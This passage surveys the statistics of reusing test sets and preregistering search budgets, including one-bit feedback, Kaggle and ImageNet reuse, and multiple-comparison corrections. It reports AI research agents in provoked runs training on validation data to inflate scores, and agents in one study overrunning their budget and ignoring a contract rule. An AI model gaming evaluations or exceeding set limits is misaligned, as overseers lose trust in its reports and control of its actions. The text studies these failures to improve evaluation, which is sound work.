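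The right step size is hard to know in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it. A submission has to beat the previous best by at least one standard error, computed from the item-by-item differences between the two. This test is weak because a submission exactly as good as the current best passes about 16% of the time, and Blum and Hardt don't correct for repeated attempts. The Ladder limits leakage, but deciding whether each accepted change is a real improvement requires a sequential test, which controls errors over a long series of decisions.

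They tried this version on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle data-science competition on photo quality. The rankings barely changed, and in the final top ten, only sixth and eighth place swapped. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to rankings, but the competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, so it could not show much benefit.

The Ladder has two known weak points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that lets entrants overfit it severely when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the guarantee weakens when one entrant holds several accounts, because the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of AI agents that share notes is in the same position as an entrant with many accounts, so it should keep one shared record of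 the best score instead of one for each agent.

### Research agents that hear only "improved" or "not improved"

Bertran and colleagues reduced the Ladder's feedback to a single bit. Their agents, running on Claude Opus, wrote training code for eight tasks, and after each attempt the server returned only "improved" or "not improved". Other agents did the same tasks but received exact scores. Each condition had three runs per task. The tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene data, classifying the sentiment of sentences, two kinds of image classification, modelling text, generating images, and predicting which of two answers people prefer.

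On all eight tasks, the agents given one-bit replies did as well as the agents given scores, or slightly better, on a separate holdout that neither group could query. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, with effects large enough that a yes-or-no reply is enough to choose between them. The experiment shows that limiting feedback does little harm to performance on sets of 5,000 items or more, but it could not show that the limit was necessary, because the agents that received scores did not overfit either.

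Because each reply is only one bit, we can prove a limit on the error by counting the possible sequences of replies. If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, each new model depends only on the replies so far. In a search that stops after 50 queries or seven improvements, the first reply is always "improved", because there is nothing yet to beat. The model at the second improvement depends only on which of the other 49 queries succeeded, so there are 49 possible models. The model at the seventh improvement depends on which six of the 49 succeeded, which allows 13,983,816 possibilities.

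All these possible models are fixed before anyone looks at the validation items. The agent's choices can therefore do no more harm than testing the whole list. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error larger than ε to 2 × exp(−2nε²). For N models, the probability that any of them has such an error is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

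**ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))**

With seven checkpoints sharing a 5% failure probability, δ is 0.05/7. For 5,000 items, the guaranteed margins are as follows.

| Improvement | Possible models | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 points |
| Second | 49 | 3.1 |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Fourteen million possibilities only double the half-width, because it depends on N only through its logarithm. The number of items matters much more. Reducing the seventh margin to 1 point would take about 110,000 items.

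The same counting applies to other kinds of feedback. An exact accuracy on n items can take n + 1 values, so, as Mania and colleagues note, K rounds allow up to (n + 1)^(K − 1) different questions. The table applies the formula to 50 candidates and 5,000 items at 95% confidence.

| What the search learns | Guaranteed half-width |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all 50 candidates are fixed | 2.8 points |
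| One bit per query, at most seven improvements | 4.7 |
| One bit per query, any number of improvements | 6.1 |
| Exact accuracy | 20 |
| Which items were right and wrong | over 50 |

These are upper limits for the worst possible search, and actual errors are usually much smaller. On the five classification tasks, the gap between validation and holdout accuracy was at most 1.9 points. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest case, 50% accuracy, so Bertran and colleagues also narrowed the margins with a formula that uses the measured accuracy. At 94% accuracy on 5,000 images, the final interval shrank from 4.7 points on each side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above.

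The guarantee holds only if the limits of 50 queries and seven improvements are fixed beforehand and the replies are the agent's only source of information about the validation items. The second condition fails if a model's original training included those items. To reduce this risk, Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained models on the larger image task.

Scores on a small test can become inflated even when the search gets little feedback from it. In Hu and Tang's main study, the search used the selection set only to choose which of four rewrites to keep, if any. That is little more than two bits per round, yet scores on 16 items ended up 13 to 20 points too high. For 20 such rounds on 16 items, the formula gives a half-width above 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

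### Rebuilding the winner from a short description

In the same paper's second method, described earlier, a fresh agent rebuilds the winning model from a short prompt and the training data. This happens after the search has finished and needs no new test items. If the original score came from quirks of the validation items, the rebuilt model should not match it.

In the ordinary runs, models rebuilt from 32-token prompts came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The prompts contributed to this result, since agents given a blank prompt only reached about the level of the original agent's first attempt.

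To test whether the method catches overfitting, Bertran and colleagues applied it to the 102 checkpoints from runs in which they had provoked overfitting by giving agents the validation examples. On several tasks, they had also shrunk the validation set or added wrong labels. They counted a checkpoint as overfitted if its validation result was more than 10% better than its holdout result. They flagged a checkpoint if its validation result was more than 5% better than that of a model rebuilt from 128 tokens.

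| Checkpoint | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted | 6 | 58 |

The false alarms can be explained without overfitting, since a short prompt can omit details that matter. The perfect detection rate is less informative than it looks because most of the overfitting was blatant, with agents training directly on the validation examples. A typical winner's curse of 1 or 2 points would go undetected under both thresholds. The method is therefore good for detecting exploited validation data but poor for estimating a small overstatement.

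The short prompt also doesn't give a useful guarantee by itself. With 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the counting formula allows an error of up to about 20 points on 5,000 items. The formula treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although only a tiny share of them are sensible training recipes.

### The record on heavily reused tests

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reusing a held-back test leads to overfitting. Larger studies in 2018 and 2019 found much less overfitting than expected.

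Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new tests by repeating the original collection process, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test.

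A drop like this could come from overfitting to the old images or from harder new ones. To separate the two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues could also bring the ImageNet scores back almost to their old level by choosing only the easiest new images, so difficulty alone could account for the drop. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier report on the CIFAR-10 experiment, had also concluded that tuning on the test probably didn't cause the drop.

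This is strong evidence that progress on the old tests was real, but weaker evidence that any one winner was the best model. The order of the models hardly changed overall, but the top ImageNet model dropped to third, and the fourth-placed model, which had scored only 0.4 points lower on the old test, rose to first.

Kaggle avoids the problem of a harder new test by shuffling the test items and splitting them into two parts. Entrants see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Among 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between the two scores, and all five had faults in their data. Three had only 90 to 209 items in at least one part of the test, one drew all its items from seven people, and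 one had not split its items at random.

In the four largest of these competitions, with up to 35,000 submissions each, the two scores agreed closely. Even among the top 10% of submissions, they differed by at most about one point. There was some sign of mild overfitting, since gaps too large for chance were more common among the top submissions than among entrants' first submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a reused test. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together.

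An average over thousands of submissions can hide overfitting in the top one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect Higgs bosons in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team finished first on the public ranking but eighth on the private one. Its procedure was more like an automated search than ordinary manual tuning is.

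A private test also has to be large enough to detect overfitting. *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, had every participant run additional private queries and used 45 of them to check for overfitting to the 5,793 public ones. The leader on the public queries ranked about third or fourth on average on the private ones, depending on the measure. With only 45 queries, that drop could easily be due to chance.

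### Why reuse did so little harm, and when it may do more

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and Mania and colleagues expect that the full answer combines them.

One explanation for why reused tests have stayed reliable is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so luck with the items raises all their scores together. Even without this similarity, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to measure about 257,000 models fixed in advance, all to within one point of their true scores. Allowing for similarity multiplies that number by four. Another explanation is that researchers mostly check whether a new model beats the best one and ignore the details of failures, which amounts to using the Ladder informally. Others have pointed out that people forget old results, and that scores are harder to exploit when each item has a thousand possible answers than when it has two.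 Bertran and colleagues favour the explanation that successful strategies have short descriptions. A description of a familiar architecture and a few settings has little room for facts about particular test items.

These explanations all assume that an agent learns about the validation data slowly, through scores. An agent that can open the validation file can instead train on the examples, and its model then stores thousands of facts about them that no short description would contain. The model also stops making the same mistakes as other models, because it gets the memorised items right. In the provoked runs, agents on every task discovered that training on validation data was the most effective strategy. Some fine-tuned on it at the end, and others mixed it into the training data from the start.

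Systems that show an agent its mistakes fall between these extremes. *MAGNET* (2026) describes an automated research loop that uses the same evaluation set to analyse errors, choose models and decide when to stop. It warns that this may fit the models to the set, and recommends a separate test for the final report. The danger is greatest when the items have yes-or-no answers, because an agent that answers "yes" to everything and sees each item marked can learn the whole answer key from one submission.

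Agents may also weaken the other explanations. They can keep complete logs, so they need not forget, and they can make thousands of queries where a person would make dozens. There is little direct evidence yet on searches that long. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) tracked held-out results throughout an agent's search and found real gains, but also a risk of overfitting to the agent's feedback.

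### Counting queries, limiting feedback and retiring a test

A query is any use of the test that can influence a later decision. The log should include failed runs, abandoned branches, checks used to decide when to stop training, and each time a person looked at a chart of test results. If several agents share results, their queries belong in one log. Counting only the runs that appear in the final paper would hide most of the leakage.

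For a few decisions, the simplest safe method is to divide the held-back test into parts and use each once. A test of 10,000 items gives five independent tests of 2,000. At 80% accuracy, each measures a single model to within about 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 for the whole test. Adding noise or giving one-bit replies becomes worthwhile when there are too many queries to give each its own part.

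If a search has to query a test many times, the server should return only as much information as the search needs. Bertran and colleagues found that one bit per query was enough in their experiments. Requiring a gain of at least one paired standard error, as the Ladder does, avoids rewarding tiny improvements. Rounding scores helps only if the rounding step is near 1/√n, which is about 1.6 percentage points for a test of n = 4,000 items. Blum and Hardt noted that Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which hides nothing on a test of that size because one item changes the score by 0.00025. Agents that need to study their mistakes can do so on a separate development set.

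A test should be retired as soon as its answers or item-by-item results reach the search, even if it has been queried only a few times. Otherwise it can stay in use until the planned number of queries runs out, or until the remaining differences between candidates are smaller than its guaranteed margin of error.

A small sealed sample can show earlier whether the reused test is losing its independence. The researcher scores the current winner and an old baseline on both the reused test and the sealed sample, then compares the winner's lead on each. Comparing raw scores would be misleading because a new sample may be harder, as the new ImageNet images were. With 5,000 reused items, 1,000 sealed ones and 10% disagreement between the two models, this check has an 80% chance of detecting a lead inflated by about 3 points. It is more likely to miss smaller inflation, and if the result changes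 the search, the sealed items are no longer independent of it.

A retired test can still be added to the selection data, since a larger selection set leads to better choices. Its replacement should come from items set aside at the start, because a test collected later may differ in difficulty. The researcher should also score the old baseline on the replacement, since its score on the retired test is no longer a fair comparison.

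## What does declaring the search budget in advance add?

Researchers who write down their plan before a search starts cannot use the scores to decide when to stop, which metric counts or which attempts to report. Each of those decisions would be a form of selection that readers of the finished paper could rarely detect. A declared budget also makes two searches comparable, since the one that tries more candidates tends to report a higher best score even when it finds nothing better. Researchers still need fresh seeds and held-back items to correct the inflation in the winner's search score, because declaring the budget does not reduce it.

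### What to declare

| The declaration fixes | So that researchers cannot |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Quietly extend a search that has failed |
| Seeds and items per candidate | Re-run a favourite until it scores well |
| Stopping rule | Stop at a lucky moment |
| Selection rule | Pick the winner by whichever rule suits it |
| Main metric | Switch to a metric that happened to improve |
| Number of finalists to confirm | Keep testing runners-up until one passes |
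| The test that decides | Choose the baseline, test or threshold that shows a gain |
| Number of complete searches | Report only the successful one |

Some of these choices greatly increase the rate of false positives. Suppose a winner is exactly as good as the baseline, and a researcher runs a two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches of new results, stopping as soon as one is significant. The researcher will find a false difference 19% of the time instead of 5%.

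Reporting only the successful search misleads even a careful reader. Suppose a researcher runs five searches of 20 equally good candidates each and publishes only the search with the highest-scoring winner, correctly stating that it tried 20. A reader who applies the formula in the first section would expect the winner's score to be 1.87 noise standard deviations too high. The correct figure is 2.51, because the winner was the best of 100 candidates.

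Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much undisclosed choices can change a result. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and others showed the reverse. Vaccaro proposes a public template in which researchers record exact model versions, full prompts and the rules for excluding failed answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried while developing the study, because a pilot is part of the search too.

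### A full declaration in practice

Metoyer's search for bonus rewards, described earlier, followed such a plan. Metoyer posted the plan in a public code repository before the first search run, so readers can check the order of events. The plan fixed the number of candidates and finalists, the seeds, the rule for choosing winners and every final test, and it listed all 120 random-search candidates. The search took 1,440 training runs, re-running the finalists took 120 and the final evaluation took 340.

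The main tests compared the CMA-ES winner with the random-search winner, a standard novelty bonus and no bonus at all. An improvement counted as meaningful only if it was statistically significant and raised the average score by at least 0.05. On a puzzle that the search had never used, the CMA-ES winner passed all three tests and beat the random-search winner by 0.159.

The two planned tests it failed compared it with the random-search winner on the training puzzles. On one puzzle it led by 0.055, more than the minimum gain, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Without the plan, it would have been easy to leave out the two failures or to present the 0.055 as a gain.

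A plan can still contain a bad rule. Before the final runs, Metoyer defined what would count as exploiting the loophole in the bonus, and one criterion was using the reset action more than once per episode. An agent acting at random would have met that criterion. Metoyer reported the result under the published definition and explained why the reset criterion meant little.

### Making the budget hold

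An AI agent may exceed its budget even when its instructions mention one. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a search built from four files: a written contract with the goal, rules and budget; an evaluator that the agent is not allowed to edit; a single script that it is allowed to edit; and a log of every attempt.

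Shin asked the agent to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth into one forecast, and ran three independent searches with a budget of about 200 attempts each. The search data ended in 2016. Shin assembled data for 2017 to 2025 and scored the winners on them only after the searches had finished. The table gives each winner's forecast error relative to that of a simple average of the forecasters' predictions, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

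| Search | Attempts | Search data | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three winners beat the simple average on the search data, but the third did worse than the average on the later data. The later period has only 36 quarters, and even its best result is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Shin also warns that the language model's training data may have included information about those years. The results therefore show that search scores can be misleading, but they are weak evidence that the first two methods work.

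All three searches exceeded their budgets because the controlling program counted attempts only before starting a new agent session, so a session already in progress could continue past the limit. The extra attempts hardly matter, since with equally good, independent candidates, going from 200 attempts to 232 adds about 0.05 noise standard deviations to the winner's expected excess. The overrun would matter more if someone had let a search continue because its results were disappointing.

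The agent also strayed from the written rules. The contract required it to tune one particular method without combining it with others, but also suggested "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. In all three searches, the agent ended up adding other techniques. Shin could see from the log when this happened, and from the later data which additions had helped.

Software can enforce a budget more strictly. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing AI research agents, each service checks the agent's remaining balance before doing any work, and a training run stops when the balance reaches zero. The agent can see the balance at any time, so it can plan how much to spend on data, training and evaluation.

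The stopping rule can be something other than a fixed number of attempts. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* stops when it reaches the first of several limits, including elapsed time, spending, three failed proposals in a row, a plateau in the scores or a target score. A target score needs care because a lucky run can reach it. Declaring the rule lets readers see that this could have happened, but only fresh evidence can remove the resulting bias.

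*Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) tests a rule that compares the best score so far with a bar calculated from the search's own earlier trials. In searches with GPT-4.1, the bar rose above the best score, and the rule stopped every search after 8 or 9 trials instead of 103. The cost fell from about $1.80 to $0.10. The confidence intervals for the out-of-sample results overlapped, so there is no clear sign that the longer searches did better. But no search found a strategy that passed the bar, so these results can't show whether the rule would stop too early when there is a good strategy to find.

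A plan can also allow for an extension. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) ran 16 AI agents and kept four in reserve, to be used only if the main comparison gave a p-value between 0.05 and 0.25. This is much safer than extending at will, but testing a second time still raises the false-positive rate, from 5% to about 7% for a normally distributed test statistic, unless the researchers lower the threshold to compensate.

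### What readers can correct from the number of trials

Reporting the number of trials afterwards is less useful than declaring it in advance, but it still helps. Readers can combine the number with an estimate of the noise to work out roughly how much luck is likely to have raised the best score, and several corrections for multiple comparisons also use it.

Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems on a test of 500 items. System A had between 3 and 50 versions, while system B always had three. All the versions had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and the researchers took the best score from each system.

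| Versions of A | A's best score is too high by | A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94% |

In a second simulation, the two systems used separate test items. Across six pairs of unequal library sizes, the system with more versions came out ahead 71 to 88% of the time.

A reader who knew both library sizes could correct most of this error. In the simulation, the noise specific to each version has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the formula from the first section predicts an excess of 4.3 points for 50 versions and 1.6 for three. Subtracting each excess from the matching score would reduce A's lead by 2.7 points, compared with a true correction of 2.5.

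But the number of trials doesn't show whether the researchers stopped at a peak, changed the metric or abandoned an earlier search. A correction based on that number can also be too large if the candidates were near-copies. Publishing the code doesn't fill these gaps either. As Vaccaro points out, it lets others repeat the final version without showing them what came before it.

On some leaderboards, readers have not known the number of trials. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that a few companies could test many model versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Google tested 10 and Amazon 7 in early 2025, and notes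 that the leaderboard's operator disputes the study's claims.

The Decoder also reports that entering ten nearly identical versions could raise a model's rating by about 100 points, which seems too much for luck alone. The ratings of the ten versions would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and on the Arena's scale voting luck produces that much variation only with fewer than 30 votes per version. With more votes, most of the gain would have to come from versions that voters really did prefer. That gain would not be a winner's curse, though it would still favor companies that could test more versions.

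Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time per company. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But their recommendation does not depend on how large the distortion was, since nobody outside can work out its size without the full set of scores.

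### Comparing methods at equal budgets

When two search methods have different budgets, a comparison between them reflects the amount of searching as well as the quality of the methods. The budget must have a stated unit, because budgets that are equal in one unit can be unequal in another. Orcetra, for example, had the same nominal time limit as its rivals but used almost twice as much time.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether automatically improving an agent's harness helps more than trying each task several times. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and allowed every method five attempts per task. The table gives average success rates over three models. In the first column, the agent has to judge its own work. In the second, it gets feedback from the task's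 tests, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes.

| Method | No tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

With tests, the evolved harness seems to add more than 11 points to the result of a single attempt. Five independent attempts with the original harness add 14, so most or all of the gain could come from trying more often. The 3-point gap may be noise, since each result is an average of only two runs on 89 tasks, but there is no sign that evolving the harness helped.

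The budgets match in attempts but probably not in total compute, since harness evolution also uses one agent to analyse failures and another to rewrite the harness. But repeated attempts take five times as much compute on every new task, while an evolved harness could be reused without further evolution. A fair test therefore also has to check whether the harness helps on new tasks.

Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution. They see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the evidence is thin. Even on the tasks used for the search, the evolved harness raised the single-attempt success rate by only 2.1 points. And if two harnesses disagree on 20% of tasks, a single comparison on 34 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about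 21 points or more. Averaging over models and runs helps, but a real gain of a few points could still go unnoticed.

Harness revision did much better on long games. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, each method had 2,000 actions per game. Letting the agent revise its harness during a game raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. On five strategy and simulation games with a 12-hour limit, the gains were smaller, at 6.4 and 3.9 points. These harnesses adapted to one game at a time, so the results support harness revision as a way to spend effort on a hard task, but don't show that it produces a harness that works on other tasks.

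### Estimating performance at each budget

A comparison at one budget may not hold at another, because one method may improve quickly and then stop while another improves slowly. Estimating performance at several budgets chosen in advance is more informative. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure for this called SIREN.

1. Run the search at each budget and freeze its shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of items that the search did not use, and split it at random into a scoring half and a reporting half.
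3. Score the shortlist on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for better candidates.
4. Apply those weights to the candidates' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.

SIREN computes confidence intervals by randomly reweighting the items many times, without rerunning the search. It uses the same random weights for every system and budget, so it can also compute intervals for the difference between two systems or two budgets.

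In one example, a DSPy search tuned prompts for the small model Qwen2.5-3B on maths questions. The untuned model scored 24.9%. SIREN's estimates after tuning were 27.8% with a budget of 500,000 tokens, 28.4% with 1.5 million, 28.7% with 3 million and 29.6% with 6.5 million. More than half of the total estimated gain came with the smallest budget.

One of the two assumptions behind the statistical guarantee is that the shortlist is fixed, so the intervals describe a single finished search at each budget. They don't include the variation between runs of the same search, which might produce different shortlists.

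The other assumption is smooth selection, meaning that a small change in the scores causes only a small change in the weights. Always picking the top scorer violates this, because a few items can change which candidate wins. In a simulation with two candidates of slightly different quality, nominal 95% intervals for that rule contained the true value only 89.8% of the time in the worst case. With smooth weights, the intervals contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

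Most teams, however, will deploy the top scorer rather than a weighted mixture. In the main experiments, SIREN's estimates were close to the shortlist's average. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of the rule it describes, SIREN was off by 0.24 points on average and the ordinary best score by 0.22, so SIREN was no more accurate here. This also means the winner's curse in these experiments averaged at most 0.22 points, less than the half-split comparison in an earlier section suggested. A team that wants to know how good its top scorer is would do better to test it on held-back items.

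### When the search cannot be planned

Committing to a search plan in advance is difficult because researchers often find out what is worth trying only by seeing what fails. An agent that writes its own code cannot list its candidates beforehand, and a surprising result may justify changing the direction of the search. Vaccaro discusses the worry that compulsory plans would discourage accidental discoveries, and replies that researchers can explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory. Vaccaro's template also allows staged plans, in which the researcher writes down how the results of one stage will determine the next.

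A stronger reply is that researchers can plan the confirmation stage in advance even when they can't plan the search. After the search, the researcher freezes the winner and writes down the baseline, the metric, the new seeds, the held-back items and the deciding test before scoring anything on those items. It then doesn't matter how many times the researcher extended the search or changed its metric, as long as the search never used the held-back items. Shin's agents strayed far from their instructions, but the later data still gave a fair test of what they found.

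Vaccaro warns that researchers could explore widely and then register only the version that worked. This is a serious problem when an experiment has no held-back data, because the registered test may repeat the lucky choice. With new items and seeds, the earlier luck doesn't carry over. Someone could still secretly score the winner on the new items before registering the plan, which is a good reason to leave those items with a separate evaluator that logs every use.

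A plan written after the search has begun can support a claim about the winner, but not about the search method. To show that one method finds better candidates than another, or that doubling the budget helps, researchers still have to fix each search's budget or at least measure how much it uses.

Researchers can resume searching after a failed confirmation, but the next confirmation needs new evidence and counts as another attempt. If a project makes five independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of passing a worthless candidate, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one. The plan should also limit how many confirmations the project may attempt.

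## Which correction for many comparisons fits which claim?

The size of the correction depends on how many candidates the researcher tests on the evidence behind the claim. One finalist tested once on fresh evidence needs no correction, however many candidates the search tried. Ten finalists tested on fresh evidence need a correction for ten comparisons. A claim based on the search scores needs a correction for every candidate tried, including the discarded ones.

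### Counting the comparisons

A test at the 5% level accepts a change as an improvement if its p-value is 0.05 or less, and it gives a false positive for one useless change in twenty. With 60 useless changes, about three will pass, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out in its analysis of prompt optimizers' edits. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 95%.

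A useless winner of a huge search has the same 5% chance of passing a new test as a useless candidate picked at random, so when the evidence is fresh, the correction only needs to count comparisons made on that evidence. The table shows the simplest correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, for a search of 1,000 candidates.

| Evidence for the claim | Comparisons | p-value needed |
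|---|---|---|
| One finalist on fresh evidence | 1 | 0.05 |
| Ten finalists on fresh evidence | 10 | 0.005 |
| The search scores | 1,000 | 0.00005 |

The count also depends on what the researcher compares. Testing ten finalists against one baseline takes ten comparisons, but testing every pair of finalists takes 45. For K models, the number of pairs is K(K − 1)/2 (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of eight models crossed with five prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs.

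If a finalist can qualify by improving on any one of three metrics, ten finalists need a correction for 30 comparisons, because each metric is another chance to qualify by luck. If a finalist has to improve on all three, a correction for ten is enough. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests seven fixed rules for when an automated evaluation may decide a case instead of deferring it. In one version, a rule must pass a separate test in each of six groups, and the paper corrects for all 42 tests. A correction for seven would be enough if the aim is only to avoid approving a bad rule, because a rule that is bad in one group can qualify only through a false positive in that group.

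Researchers can test each finalist at the full 5% level, without a correction, if they test in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. The chance that any useless finalist passes is still at most 5%, because the first useless one in the order has to pass before any other can be tested. The order has to come from the search or the plan, not from the new results. The drawback is that a good finalist goes untested if an earlier one fails.

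### Any false positive, or a small share of them

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the second measure. If R is the number of accepted results and V is the number of those that are false, then

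**family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)**

**false discovery rate = E(V/R), with V/R = 0 when R = 0**

Suppose a search tests 100 changes to a training recipe and typically accepts 40, of which two on average are useless. The false discovery rate is about 5%. The family-wise error rate, which is the chance of accepting at least one useless change, is about 86% if the number of useless changes accepted follows a Poisson distribution.

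Controlling the family-wise error rate fits the claim "this winner is better", because a single false positive would make that claim false. Benjamini and Hochberg give the same advice when several new treatments are compared with a standard and only one will be chosen. For the claim "most of these changes help", the false discovery rate is the right one to control. A list of 40 changes still supports that claim if 38 are useful, and requiring a list with no false positives would mean discarding many of the 38.

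The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, not to each change on it. If a team picks one change from the 40 because it needs the least compute, the chance that this change is useless could be far above 5%. The team is then claiming a single winner and should test it as one. A recipe that combines all 40 changes also needs its own test, which counts as one comparison. Two useless changes may do little harm, but a false positive can also be a change that makes things worse, and only a fresh test of the combined recipe can measure the net effect.

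If no change in the set helps, the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal, because any accepted result is false, which makes the share of false results 100%. Otherwise the false discovery rate is the same or lower. A procedure that limits the family-wise error rate therefore also limits the false discovery rate, but the reverse isn't always true.

The two rates also behave differently when a project runs many searches. If ten independent searches each have a family-wise error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive among them can be as high as 40%. By contrast, *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) notes that if each of several large sets of tests has a false discovery rate of 5%, the combined results do too, provided the sets contain some real effects.

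### Four procedures on ten p-values

Suppose ten changes give these p-values on fresh evidence: 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.021, 0.028, 0.045, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Without a correction, seven pass at the 5% level. All four procedures below sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare them with stricter thresholds.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
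|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| **Accepted** | 7 uncorrected | **2** | **3** | **6** | **1** |

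**Bonferroni** divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/10 = 0.005, and counts every p-value at or below that as significant. If each of the ten tests has a 0.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5%.

**Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at 0.012, which is above 0.05/7. The thresholds can rise because, if the results accepted so far are all real, fewer useless changes remain to cause an error, and if one is false, the error has already happened. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer results, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for the tests themselves.

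**Benjamini–Hochberg** compares the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/10, finds the largest rank that passes, and accepts that result and everything above it in the table. The sixth p-value passes (0.028 against 0.030), and the seventh doesn't. With a cutoff of 0.028, ten useless changes would produce 0.28 false positives on average. Six results pass, so the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.28/6 = 4.7%. Raising the cutoff to 0.045 to include the seventh result would increase the estimate to 0.45/7 = 6.4%.

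**Benjamini–Yekutieli** does the same after dividing the level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93. Only the first p-value passes.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* reports that switching from Bonferroni to Holm changed which rule its procedure selected, with the same data and error level. The largest of the seven p-values was 0.0397, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0071 but below Holm's threshold of 0.05 at the last rank.

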